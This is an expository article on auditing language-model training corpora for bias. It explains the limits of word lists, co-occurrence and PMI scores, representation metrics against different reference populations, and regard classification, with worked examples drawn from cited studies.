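# Auditing Text Training Corpora for Bias Beyond Word Lists

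## Bias in a text corpus and what word lists miss

A training corpus is a collection of texts from which a language model learns to predict words. Auditing a corpus for bias means examining those texts for properties that could lead a model to treat groups of people unequally, for example women and men or followers of different religions. The usual tool is a word list, a fixed set of words that a program searches for to find mentions of a group or to flag text as biased or offensive. Word lists catch a lot, but they miss some kinds of bias altogether, because bias often lies in what a passage says about people or in which people the corpus leaves out, and neither depends on any particular word.

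Modern corpora are large and draw on many kinds of text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, examined six of them. Their copy of Wikipedia had 6.4 million articles and 4.3 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the web corpus Falcon RefinedWeb had 968 million pages and 600 billion tokens. Besides web pages, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Large Language Models*, list books, social media, program code, scientific papers, public records and text written by other models among the usual sources. Each source has its own slant. Web text can be hateful because nobody moderated it, while academic papers are more neutral but lack the range of everyday speech. The choice of which texts to include can also skew a corpus, even when every text in it is harmless.

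In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a web-scale corpus. In fine-tuning, developers then train it on much smaller sets assembled for a purpose, such as instructions with good answers, or pairs of answers that people have ranked. The 21 public fine-tuning sets that Nayeem and Rafiei audited hold 11.6 million samples in total. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and that later stages mainly change its style. A pretraining corpus is far too big for an auditor to read, and most of its writers never thought of training a model. A fine-tuning set may hold only thousands of examples, few enough to check by hand, and its slant reflects the choices of the people who wrote or selected them.

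### What "bias" means

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), published by the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". A note extends "treatment" to any kind of action, including perception, representation, prediction and decision. Representation is the important one for texts, because describing a group, or failing to mention it, is a way of treating it.

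The definition is neutral, because a program that sorts things into classes has to treat some inputs differently from others. ISO/IEC therefore use a separate word, fairness, for a system's effects on people. They give the example of a university that hires far more people with relevant qualifications than their share of the population, which is biased in the general sense but can still be fair. So a systematic difference that an auditor finds in a corpus is not necessarily wrong.

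ISO/IEC defines data bias as properties of data that, if unaddressed, "lead to AI systems that perform better or worse for different ...". This is a little narrow for language models, since a model can write accurate and fluent prose about everybody and still cast women as assistants. A wider working definition of data bias is a property of the corpus that can make a model trained on it treat groups differently. Model bias is a systematic difference in how a trained model treats groups, measured on its outputs or on the probabilities it assigns to words. For example, most nurses in a corpus may be women, which is data bias, and a model trained on it may then continue "The nurse said that" with "she" nine times in ten, which is model bias. Reducing data bias may not reduce model bias. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed bias from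 texts, fine-tuned models on the result, and saw no consistent improvement on tests of model bias.

Görge and colleagues also sort types of data bias by where an auditor can measure them. Some appear in a single passage, such as a slur or an explicit stereotype (a sentence that attributes a trait or behaviour to a group). Others appear only across a whole corpus, for example when it contains ten thousand stories about male engineers and forty about women engineers, each unremarkable on its own.

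Many studies of bias never define it. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and that 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of system performance. Researchers used "racial bias" both for sentiment software that scores a sentence differently when the name in it changes and for toxicity detectors that rate tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Such a detector harms people because of how they write, while a stereotype in a news story harms people whom someone else is writing about, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

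Blodgett and colleagues want every study of bias to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Their survey covered systems and left out studies that measure bias in texts themselves, but their complaint applies there too. Görge and colleagues, writing about corpora, count the lack of clear and consistent definitions among the field's basic obstacles.

### How a word-list audit works

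The auditor picks the groups to compare and lists words that refer to each. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) uses eight words per gender, including "she", "woman" and "daughter" for women and "he", "man" and "son" for men. A program then splits the corpus into words and counts the matches. An auditor looking for offensive text does the same with a list of slurs and obscenities, and may have the program discard every page with a match. The builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, did this.

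Word-list counting is still used because it needs no trained model and little computing power, and because anyone can check it. A reader who doubts a result can look up the sentences behind it, and a second team with the same list and corpus will get the same numbers.

A word list suits the question in Nayeem and Rafiei's recent audit of American and British English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of variants that differ in spelling or vocabulary and computed the American share of each pair's occurrences. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and in all 21 fine-tuning sets, where they made up 76% of 28.9 million matches. A list of word forms measures spelling almost directly, though imperfectly, since some American writers also use "catalogue" and "dialogue".

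Attitudes towards people are harder to read off word forms, and auditors who want to get at them usually count co-occurrence: how often two words turn up close together, in the same sentence or within a window of, say, ten words. Raw counts mislead, because a common word co-occurs with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that chance alone would produce:

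PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ]

Here P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of finding each word in a stretch of text, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding both. A PMI of 0 means that the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point means that they appear together twice as often relative to chance.

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, female words in 200,000 and male words in 300,000. If "nurse" occurred independently of gendered words, it would appear with a female word in 200 sentences and with a male word in 300. If the actual counts are 600 and 150, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(600/200), or about 1.58, for female words and log₂(150/300), or −1, for male words. The scores differ by about 2.58, and 2 to the power of 2.58 is about 6, so a sentence with a female word is six times as likely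 to contain "nurse" as a sentence with a male word.

Valentini and colleagues, who measure bias by this difference, found a ratio of about 3.7 for "nurse" in the 2014 English Wikipedia. They also worked out the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm, which is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of co-occurrences with female and male words. For the invented counts of 600 and 150, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 5.0 to 7.2. With only 8 and 2 co-occurrences, the ratio would still be six, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 28, and an auditor could conclude very little from it.

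Counting words is almost as accurate as using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from its contexts. Valentini and colleagues compared the scores of occupations with the share of women in each according to US census data. The count-based PMI measure correlated with those shares at 0.69, and two embedding measures each reached 0.71. Embeddings handle rare words better because they can link two words that never appear together but appear in similar contexts. For the same reason, nobody can trace an embedding score back to particular sentences.

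According to the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, very rare words tend to get very high PMI scores, and negative scores are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous, so many users replace them with zero. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed PMI on samples of two pretraining corpora to check whether the stereotypes a model prefers match the associations in its training text.

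A high association score does not by itself show bias. "Pregnant" co-occurs with female words far more than chance predicts, but this association is harmless. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) contrasts it with "successful" and "intelligent", which in an unbiased world would score near zero for every gender. The score is calculated the same way for all three words, so the auditor has to explain why one association does harm and another does not. Blodgett and colleagues found this reasoning missing.

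### Four failures of word lists

Precision and recall describe how well a method flags biased text. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly biased, and recall is the share of truly biased items that the method flags. If a corpus contains 240 biased sentences and a word list flags 100 sentences, 60 of which are biased, the list has a precision of 60% and a recall of 25%. An auditor who reports only one of these figures can make a poor method look good. For example, a list containing only one unmistakable slur will have excellent precision but miss almost all the biased text.

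Word lists lose precision because many words have several senses. A list that includes "blind" as a disability term also matches "She pulled down the blind and went to bed", where the word means a window covering. Udagawa and colleagues give the examples "blind date" and "Asian cuisine". The second is harder to filter out because existing dictionaries of word senses do not separate "Asian" as applied to food from "Asian" as applied to people. Such false matches inflate the count for a group and associate it with whatever words appear nearby. Word sense disambiguation, in which a program decides which sense of a word a sentence uses, removes many of them.

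Negation and quotation cause a different error. The sentence "It is a myth that old people cannot learn to code" is about the right group and uses the words in the right sense, but it rejects the stereotype. A co-occurrence count still pairs "old people" with "cannot learn", just as it would if the sentence endorsed the stereotype, so a corpus full of rebuttals can score as badly as one full of prejudice. Keyword filters fail in the same way. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes how a medical article on suicide prevention can be labeled toxic because it contains "self-harm".

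Some stereotypes contain no listed word. A local reader would understand "People from that side of the river never pay their debts," but the sentence matches nothing on the list. Görge and colleagues acknowledge two such gaps in their method. A writer may use an insult in place of a group's ordinary name, or may spread the stereotype over two sentences, as in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers," where the group word is in the first sentence and the stereotype is in the second. Their procedure checks sentences against the word list first and passes only the matches to a language model that detects stereotypes, so a better model cannot recover what the list misses. A longer list helps up to a point, but the added words tend to be ambiguous, so precision falls as recall rises.

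Word lists can also miss the absence of a group from the text. If a corpus contained 5,000 profiles of surgeons, all of them men, and no offensive sentences, a list of offensive words would return nothing. A list of gendered words would return a very low count for women, but only if the auditor thought to count them. Görge and colleagues count references to Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, so their result would be the same whether a corpus mentioned Sikhs a million times or never. PMI does not help either. If "woman" and "surgeon" never occur together, their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The common practice of replacing negative scores with zero then gives the pair the same score as two words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

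Precision and recall also don't measure a group's absence, because both count items in the corpus and a missing group has no items to flag or overlook. A method could score perfectly on both and still report nothing about the 5,000 surgeons.

### Contextual and structural bias

Word lists mishandle double meanings, rebuttals and unlisted wording because a passage's message can change while its listed words stay the same. Contextual bias is bias that depends on the surrounding text rather than on any one word. A simple test is to keep the group word, rewrite the rest and see whether the judgement changes. "Old people cannot learn to code" and "Old people taught half this office to code" mention the same group and share many words, but only the first is a stereotype.

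The surgeon profiles show structural bias, which is bias in how a text or corpus is composed: who is present, acts, speaks, writes or is absent. An auditor won't find it by rereading one profile more carefully. The auditor also has to state the standard of comparison by which 5,000 men out of 5,000 is lopsided, such as the real share of women among surgeons or an equal split.

Contextual and structural bias can both occur in a single passage or across a whole corpus. One article about planning permission for a mosque can be structurally biased if it quotes six neighbours and no Muslim. An implicit stereotype, an association between a group and a trait that shows only across many texts, can build up from contexts that each look harmless.

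The terms "structural" and "contextual" have other uses in the literature, which matters when comparing results. The scheme for gender bias that Hitti and colleagues proposed in 2019, described in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), uses "structural" only for bias in how sentences are constructed. In "A programmer should back up his work", for example, the writer assumes that a person of unknown gender is male. The "his" also counts as structural when the term refers to composition, because it leaves women out of a statement about programmers. The scheme uses "contextual" for bias in tone, wording or context, which takes background information and human perception to recognise, so the two definitions of that term nearly agree. Nayeem and Rafiei use "structural bias" for an advantage that one variety of English has across several components of model development,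 from the data to the output.

An accurate news report of a racist attack is a hard case for these definitions. A word list may well flag the sentence "Three men shouted racist abuse at a Somali shopkeeper and broke his window, police said" for "racist" or "abuse". But the sentence contains no contextual bias, because it describes what three particular men did and attributes no trait to Somalis or any other group. If the writer had begun with "More trouble in the Somali quarter last night", the report would be biased, because it would shift the blame to the neighbourhood while giving the same facts.

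Structural bias depends on what else is in the article and the corpus. If the article quotes the police and the attackers' lawyer but never the shopkeeper, its selection of speakers is lopsided. If Somalis appear in the corpus almost only as victims of crime, the corpus is structurally biased even though every report in it is true.

Researchers have treated such reports in opposite ways. Udagawa and colleagues discuss a report that three white men attacked a man while making racist comments. They label it negative towards white people, which makes it a candidate for removal when a corpus has too many negative sentences about that group. They keep the sentence "Not every white person is racist". Mendu and colleagues instead put neutral reporting in a separate class, "Topical", which they want to preserve, and use "Toxic" only for text that promotes harm. The two classes are hard to separate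 in practice. Most of their trained classifier's false alarms were pages that merely reported an incident, and its precision on toxic text about hate and violence was only 0.59, with a recall of 0.44.

By the definitions given here, Mendu and colleagues are right that the passage is not biased. Udagawa and colleagues have a legitimate worry about the balance of the corpus, but deletion is a blunt way to address it. Removing the report makes the corpus less negative about white people, but it also removes a victim of a racist attack and so changes who is represented in the corpus.

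## Who appears in a corpus, and in what proportion

Deleting one report of a racist attack on Somalis barely changes how a corpus represents them if it mentions them in a million other places, but changes it a lot if only three texts mention them. An auditor therefore has to judge representation across the whole corpus, by asking three questions that people often confuse: whom the texts are about, who wrote them, and whose viewpoint they carry. The answers can differ even for a single page. If a British journalist writes about a holiday in Lagos and copies half the piece from a Nigerian government brochure, the page is about Nigerians, a Briton wrote it, and much of it carries the government's view.

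Three of the data biases that Görge and colleagues list are relevant here. Representation bias means that groups do not appear equally often. Population bias means that their shares do not match the population the corpus is supposed to reflect. Content production bias means that texts written by different groups of users differ in structure, vocabulary or meaning. Of these, they measure only representation bias, using word lists.

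### Building the word lists

Their test corpus is Small Heap, 50 million tokens of English that other researchers sampled from a larger collection. It mixes web pages, news and Wikipedia articles to imitate the corpus used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Görge and colleagues found the published word lists too short or too loose. Some counted "nurse" as a word for women, and one included the pair "cow" and "bull". So they asked a language model for candidates and set six conditions for each word:

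1. It refers to a group or to a member of that group.
2. Its spelling is correct.
3. It belongs to one group only, which rules out "manager" as a word for men.
4. It does not rest on an association, such as "European" for Christians.
5. It is not a compound like "male developer", because a program might count the phrase once and the "male" inside it again.
6. It is not a personal name. "Jordan" may be a man or a woman, and a man called Markus need not be Christian.

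GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced 300 words per group in each of 15 runs. Removing duplicates left 1,154 words for women and 1,358 for men, which automatic filtering and a human check reduced to 142 of each. A program first dropped every word that never occurs in Small Heap. It then ranked the remaining pairs, such as "bride" and "groom", by how often the female word occurs and again by how often the male word occurs, and kept the top 300 from each ranking. Many pairs were in both, so 324 went to a person for checking, who rejected 182. Without the human check, more than half the pairs on the list would be wrong, and the errors would be among common words, where they distort the counts most.

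One member of the team did all the checking, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. Some decisions look doubtful. When the team cleaned an older published list using the same conditions, they kept "governor" and "governess" as a pair, although a governess is a children's teacher, not a female governor. For religion, the prompt included "monk" as a good example of a Buddhist word, but the checker later removed it as ambiguous.

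Religion and age also needed a different way of choosing candidate words. Ranking by frequency put words like "community" at the top for Christianity and "protestant" much lower, so the team checked the first 100 words in the order the model produced them. The resulting lists vary in length, with 75 words for Islam and 18 for Buddhism. There are 83 for young people and only 19 for the middle-aged, because few English words mean only "middle-aged".

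Excluding names from the word list keeps precision high but lowers recall. "Marie Curie discovered polonium" mentions a woman but contains no listed word. To find such people, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) used software to extract people's names from 102,727 documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then looked up each person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a free database. This method would find Curie but not an obscure assistant in her laboratory. The lookup also adds bias. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which linked names to Wikipedia and a related database, acknowledges that both include more men than women and more Westerners than people from formerly colonised countries.

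### From counts to a score

With their gender list, Görge and colleagues counted 235,461 female and 592,243 male mentions in Small Heap. They turned the counts into a single number with the Demographic Representation score (DR), which they adapted from HELM, a suite of tests for language models:

DR = ½ × Σ | cᵢ / C − 1/M |

Here M is the number of groups, cᵢ is the number of mentions of group i, and C is the number of mentions of all groups. The score measures how far the observed shares are from equal shares, and is 0 when they are equal.

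Of the 827,704 mentions counted for gender, 28.4% are of women and 71.6% are of men. Each share is 0.216 away from one half. The two distances add up to about 0.431, and half of that gives a DR of 0.216. DR is the share of all mentions that would have to move from men to women to make the two equal, in this case 178,391 mentions.

The paper gives the range of the score as 0 to 1/M, which is wrong for more than two groups. The score is highest when one group has every mention. That group is then 1 − 1/M above its equal share, and each of the other M − 1 groups is 1/M below. These distances add up to 2(M − 1)/M, and the score is half of that, or (M − 1)/M. Both formulas give 0.5 for two groups, so the error doesn't affect gender. For five religions, the paper's formula gives a maximum of 0.2, but the true maximum is 0.8, and the paper's own score is 0.41. Its age score of 0.355 also exceeds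 the formula's limit of one third.

The correct maximum matters when an auditor compares attributes with different numbers of groups.

| Attribute | Groups | Largest group's share | DR | Maximum | DR as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | Male, 72% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Age | 3 | Young, 69% | 0.36 | 0.67 | 53% |
| Religion | 5 | Christianity, 61% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 51% |

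On the raw scores religion looks the most lopsided of the three. Relative to what is possible, age is slightly worse.

DR hardly depends on the length of the word list. Görge and colleagues added words in order of frequency and found that, after the first 30, each additional word changed the gender score by less than 0.00001. Cutting all three age lists to 19 words changed the age score by only 0.0083. Editing the text does change the gender score, which fell to 0.145 in a gender-neutral version of Small Heap and to 0.080 after the team swapped male words for female ones.

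A score can be stable and still be based on the wrong words, because a few very common words determine it. In the counts Meta published in 2023 for Llama 2's pretraining data, "he" and its forms appeared in more documents than "she" and its forms, but "female" appeared in more documents than "male". Writers often mention a person's sex only when they find it unusual, as in "a female pilot". A list of pronouns and a list of nouns and adjectives can therefore give opposite results, and adding rare words to either list will not reveal the problem.

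DR also doesn't measure how much text there is. Small Heap mentions Buddhism 377 times in 50 million tokens. If it mentioned every other religion 377 times too, its DR would be a perfect 0, but a model would still have very little text about any of them to learn from.

### Which shares to compare with

Görge and colleagues note that an auditor can replace equal shares with population shares, which turns DR into a measure of population bias. In the formula, each 1/M becomes rᵢ, the target share for group i. The maximum becomes 1 minus the smallest target share, because the worst case is a corpus that mentions only the group with that share.

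The choice of reference matters a great deal for religion. The table below compares the shares of mentions in Small Heap with three references. The world column uses rough figures of 2.3 billion Christians, 2 billion Muslims, 1.2 billion Hindus, 300 million Buddhists and 15 million Jews. The American column assumes that 62% of adults are Christian, 2% Jewish and 1% each Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist. Both columns leave out people of other religions or none, as the word lists do.

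| Religion | Share of mentions | Equal shares | World population | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 60.9% | 20% | 39.6% | 92.5% |
| Islam | 19.7% | 20% | 34.4% | 1.5% |
| Judaism | 15.4% | 20% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Hinduism | 2.6% | 20% | 20.6% | 1.5% |
| Buddhism | 1.4% | 20% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| DR | | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Islam is almost exactly on target if each religion should get an equal share of mentions. It has little more than half the mentions it should have by world population, and about thirteen times too many by American population. Judaism ranges from slightly under-represented to sixty times over-represented, depending on the standard. Christianity is over-represented by the first two standards and under-represented by the American one. The three scores are close together and don't reflect these differences, so an auditor who publishes only the score leaves out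 most of the result.

Equal shares give every group the same target regardless of its size, but that target depends on how the auditor draws the groups. If the list split Christianity into Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox, there would be seven groups, and Christianity's combined target would rise from one fifth of the mentions to three sevenths. Population shares avoid this problem, because splitting a group also splits its share. However, the auditor must choose which population to use, and a small group's target can shrink to almost nothing. At its world share, Judaism would have about 70 mentions in Small Heap instead of 4,227.

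A third option is to fit the reference to the subject. A history of Thai temples should mention Buddhists far more often than Hindus or Christians. For occupations, the fitted reference is usually the make-up of the workforce. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, object to using it by default. They asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%. The models produced too many women by all three standards, but a model that made 40% of its executives women would be above the workforce share and below the other two.

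Zheng and colleagues argue that workforce statistics reflect schooling, hiring and discrimination, and that their accuracy does not make them the right standard for invented characters. They would accept these statistics for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a period of history. For ordinary invented characters they prefer the resident population, because the prompt names a place and the people who live there have a claim to appear in stories about it. They call this a premise that others may reject. The choice of standard has a large effect on the scores. When they replaced population targets with equal shares and left the generated texts unchanged, scores for individual combinations of role and place moved by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That test covered race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender, and population shares are much further from equal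 for those three than for gender.

Zheng and colleagues' argument concerns invented people, but much of a corpus is about real ones. A newspaper that profiles executives cannot choose their sex, so for news the workforce share is a fair test of whether reporters overlook women who hold the job. For novels, the objection applies in full. In both cases, a reference fitted to the subject cannot show whether the choice of subjects is itself skewed. A corpus with 9,000 articles on church history and ten on Hindu temples could match its reference in every article and still teach a model almost nothing about Hindus. To detect that imbalance, the auditor needs to compare the whole corpus with equal or population shares.

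### Who wrote the text

Most web pages do not state who wrote them, let alone the writer's gender or religion, so auditors usually look at where a text comes from. Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages, and its most frequent sites in December 2025 included blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com and europa.eu. English accounts for nearly half of a typical month's pages. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much social media. A corpus can therefore include text about people who write only in closed groups without including anything they wrote.

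The people who assemble datasets are also concentrated in a few places. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* reports a finding of the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. The group examined more than 1,800 datasets and found that most came from Europe and North America, while creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. The figure describes who built the datasets, not how often the texts in them mention Africans.

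Language is also a poor guide to authorship, as the Dutch collections described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, has about 8 billion Dutch tokens, most of them from library material around 140 years old. That material predates Dutch women's right to vote by decades. A count of "man" and "woman" would work on these books but would not reveal their age. Old books dominate because they are free of copyright and most new ones are not.

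To get more modern text, van Oort and colleagues built a corpus with 36 billion additional Dutch tokens. Some of it comes from machine-translated transcripts of English and Spanish YouTube videos, whose speakers may never have been to the Netherlands. A program generated other sentences from Wikidata entries, and a language model smoothed the wording. These sentences have no human author in the usual sense, and the only people they describe are well known, because the team removed anyone without a Wikipedia page for privacy.

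### Whose viewpoint the text carries

An auditor can look for government viewpoints by checking who published each page. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched two public web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites. It collected 118 million articles in 114 languages but dropped countries with 10,000 pages or fewer, so the collection cannot show how much of the two corpora comes from small states' media.

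Checking websites misses text that has spread beyond its publisher. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public web corpus, for long stretches of wording that matched known state media. Their reference texts were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

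Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a search by website would have missed the rest. The overall share also understates how common such text is where it matters most, in documents that mention political leaders and institutions. Between 3% and 24% of these matched, depending on the keyword. Like a word list, matching cannot distinguish quotation from endorsement. A foreign newspaper that quotes a scripted article at length to criticise it can also match, so an auditor has to read a sample of the matches to find out how often this happens.

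Political leaning is harder to trace because it doesn't come from a single publisher. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label documents from six training sets, four for pretraining and two for fine-tuning, as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They took large random samples of most sets and excluded code, mathematics and non-English text.

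| Training set | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
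| Dolci DPO | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 on ranked answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six sets lean left. The fine-tuning sets contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text is more one-sided. Although their builders filtered them differently, the four pretraining corpora contain similar positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with an average correlation of 0.96.

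The labels are less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest. On a test set of American news articles, the models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral articles. In the training sets, only 2% to 6% of documents received such a label, so ordinary web text must be easier to recognise as neutral. But with so many neutral documents, even a low false-positive rate could account for a large share of those labelled political. The second test set came from web documents but contained no neutral texts, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate for web text.

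Ceron and colleagues also checked the result against the websites of 94 popular American news outlets. Of the documents that came from left- or right-leaning outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This is limited support for the result, because the team classified 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning. The check shows that the corpora resemble popular American news, but it provides little evidence about whether their builders favoured a side. The scale is also American, since the instructions to the labelling models defined "left" by Democratic or progressive views and "right" by Republican or conservative ones, yet the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi was one of the common topics among the political documents.

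Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the composition of their data rather than hold it to an equal balance of left and right. They point out that giving every opinion the same room would mean including defenses of Nazism. Deleting left-leaning documents until the two sides were equal would probably also remove much of what the corpus contains about women and minorities. In their list of topics, documents about gender equality, the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, and the representation of women in the media were mostly left-leaning, while those about Christianity and gun laws were more often right-leaning.

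## What a sentence says about a group

A corpus can mention women and men equally often and still describe the men as capable and the women as pretty. Counts of group words do not show this, so an auditor has to label sentences by what they say about the group. A web-scale corpus has too many sentences for people to label, and running a large language model over all of them is expensive. The usual workaround is distillation, in which a large model labels a sample and the auditor trains a much smaller model on those labels to label the rest.

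Udagawa and colleagues at IBM built a system of this kind and tried it on sentences from over 3 million English documents in Common Crawl. It searches for 97 keywords in ten classes, such as religion, disability and place of residence. Of these keywords, 63 are nationalities and none are for age. Each group has only one keyword, so the program finds sentences about women that contain "female" but misses those that only use "woman", "she" or "mother". This still yields plenty of sentences for studying associations, but they are unrepresentative because "female" is more common in police descriptions and statistics than in ordinary talk about women.

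### Deciding whether a word refers to a person

Keywords with several senses produced false matches, such as female fireflies, poor reviews and a photographer named Christian Byrt. Udagawa and colleagues used word sense disambiguation to remove them. They wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and trained a classifier to determine from the sentence, keyword and definition whether the keyword has that meaning in the sentence. The classifier accepts "a group of Asian visitors" and rejects "traditional Asian cuisine".

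The training labels came from Mixtral-8x22B, a large open model from Mistral AI. For each keyword, it read 1,000 sentences, explained how each one used the word, and then answered yes, no or unsure. "Unsure" counted as no. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, learned to reproduce these answers.

Udagawa and colleagues checked the copy with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

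κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

RoBERTa and Mixtral agreed with an average kappa of about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both models answered yes half the time, they would give the same answer on about 80% of sentences. On a few keywords, people agreed with each other and with the models at similar levels, from 0.56 to 0.70, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. For example, the system accepts a sentence about cruelty by "the Japanese authorities" as being about Japanese people, but readers could reasonably disagree on whether a government counts.

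### Measuring regard

The next step is regard classification, which labels whether a passage presents the group or its members positively, neutrally or negatively. Regard differs from tone. "The Somali surgeon wept when her patient died" is sad but not negative about the surgeon. An older regard classifier had been trained only on templates such as "XYZ was regarded as", so it was a poor fit for web text. Udagawa and colleagues therefore had a smaller Mixtral model label 50,000 sentences per keyword and trained a second RoBERTa on those labels. The labeling instructions described negative regard as bad character, lack of ability or illegal activity.

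The reported F1 score combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The classifier reached 0.91 on the micro average, which pools all the sentences, and 0.82 on the macro average, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Both figures are good, but the test labels also came from Mixtral models. The scores therefore show that the small model copies the large one well, but not whether the large one is right.

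According to *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), a name alone can change the labels that language models give a text. The models judged character negatively when names were Arab- or Black-associated, and they rated all four minority groups in the study lower on self-discipline. A regard classifier trained on such labels would inherit the prejudice it is supposed to measure.

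A model can estimate the total correctly even when many of its labels are wrong. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets. One, Zephyr, got the share of hate speech exactly right, but only because its many misses and many false alarms cancelled out. That might be enough for an auditor who only wants the share, but not for one who plans to delete the flagged sentences, because the model would remove many harmless sentences and leave many hateful ones.

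### Adding regard to word associations

With regard labels in hand, Udagawa and colleagues could improve on plain co-occurrence. Their baseline is a frequency score for a word w and a group a:

frequency bias = P(w | a) / average of P(w | a) over all groups in the class

P(w | a) is the probability that a sentence mentioning the group contains the word. A score of 3 means that the word turns up three times as often with this group as with the average group in its class. The new score adds a regard label r and takes the smaller of two terms:

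combined bias = min [ frequency bias, P(r | w, a) / average of P(r | w, a) over the three labels ]

The three label probabilities add up to 1, so their average is one third. The regard term is therefore three times the share of sentences with that label, and the combined score cannot exceed 3. Because the combined score is the smaller of the two terms, a word ranks high only if it is both unusually common with the group and mostly found in sentences with the chosen regard.

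If "supremacist" occurs with "white" five times as often as with the average group, and 80% of those sentences are negative, the terms are 5 and 2.4. Its negative score is 2.4, the smaller of the two. If "collar" occurs with "white" four times as often as with the average group, but only 10% of those sentences are negative, the terms are 4 and 0.3, so its score is only 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the rankings from Common Crawl follow the same pattern.

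| Group | Some of the top words by frequency alone | Some of the top words with negative regard |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | palestinian, israeli, syrian, lebanon | terrorist, assaults, bomb, destruction |
| Black | starbucks, unarmed, brutality, custody | fatally, cops, breathe, shot, misconduct |
| White | supremacist, collar, privileged, blond | supremacist, racists, mob, roof, guilty |

The most frequent words for Arabs are mostly names of places and peoples, as expected. The combined score adds "terrorist", a familiar stereotype, and its positive version adds "generosity" and "hospitality". For white people, "supremacist" ranks first by both frequency and the combined score, but only the combined score shows that the sentences portray white people negatively. The frequency list also contains "collar", presumably from "white-collar", which describes a kind of job. The word-sense step evidently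 failed to remove some of those sentences.

To test the ranking, the team used SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes about nationalities. The combined score recovered 25% of the positive stereotypes and 47% of the negative ones within the first 500 words for each of 53 nationalities. Frequency alone recovered 16% and 25%. The combined score is a clear improvement, but it still misses more than half of the stereotypes people had listed.

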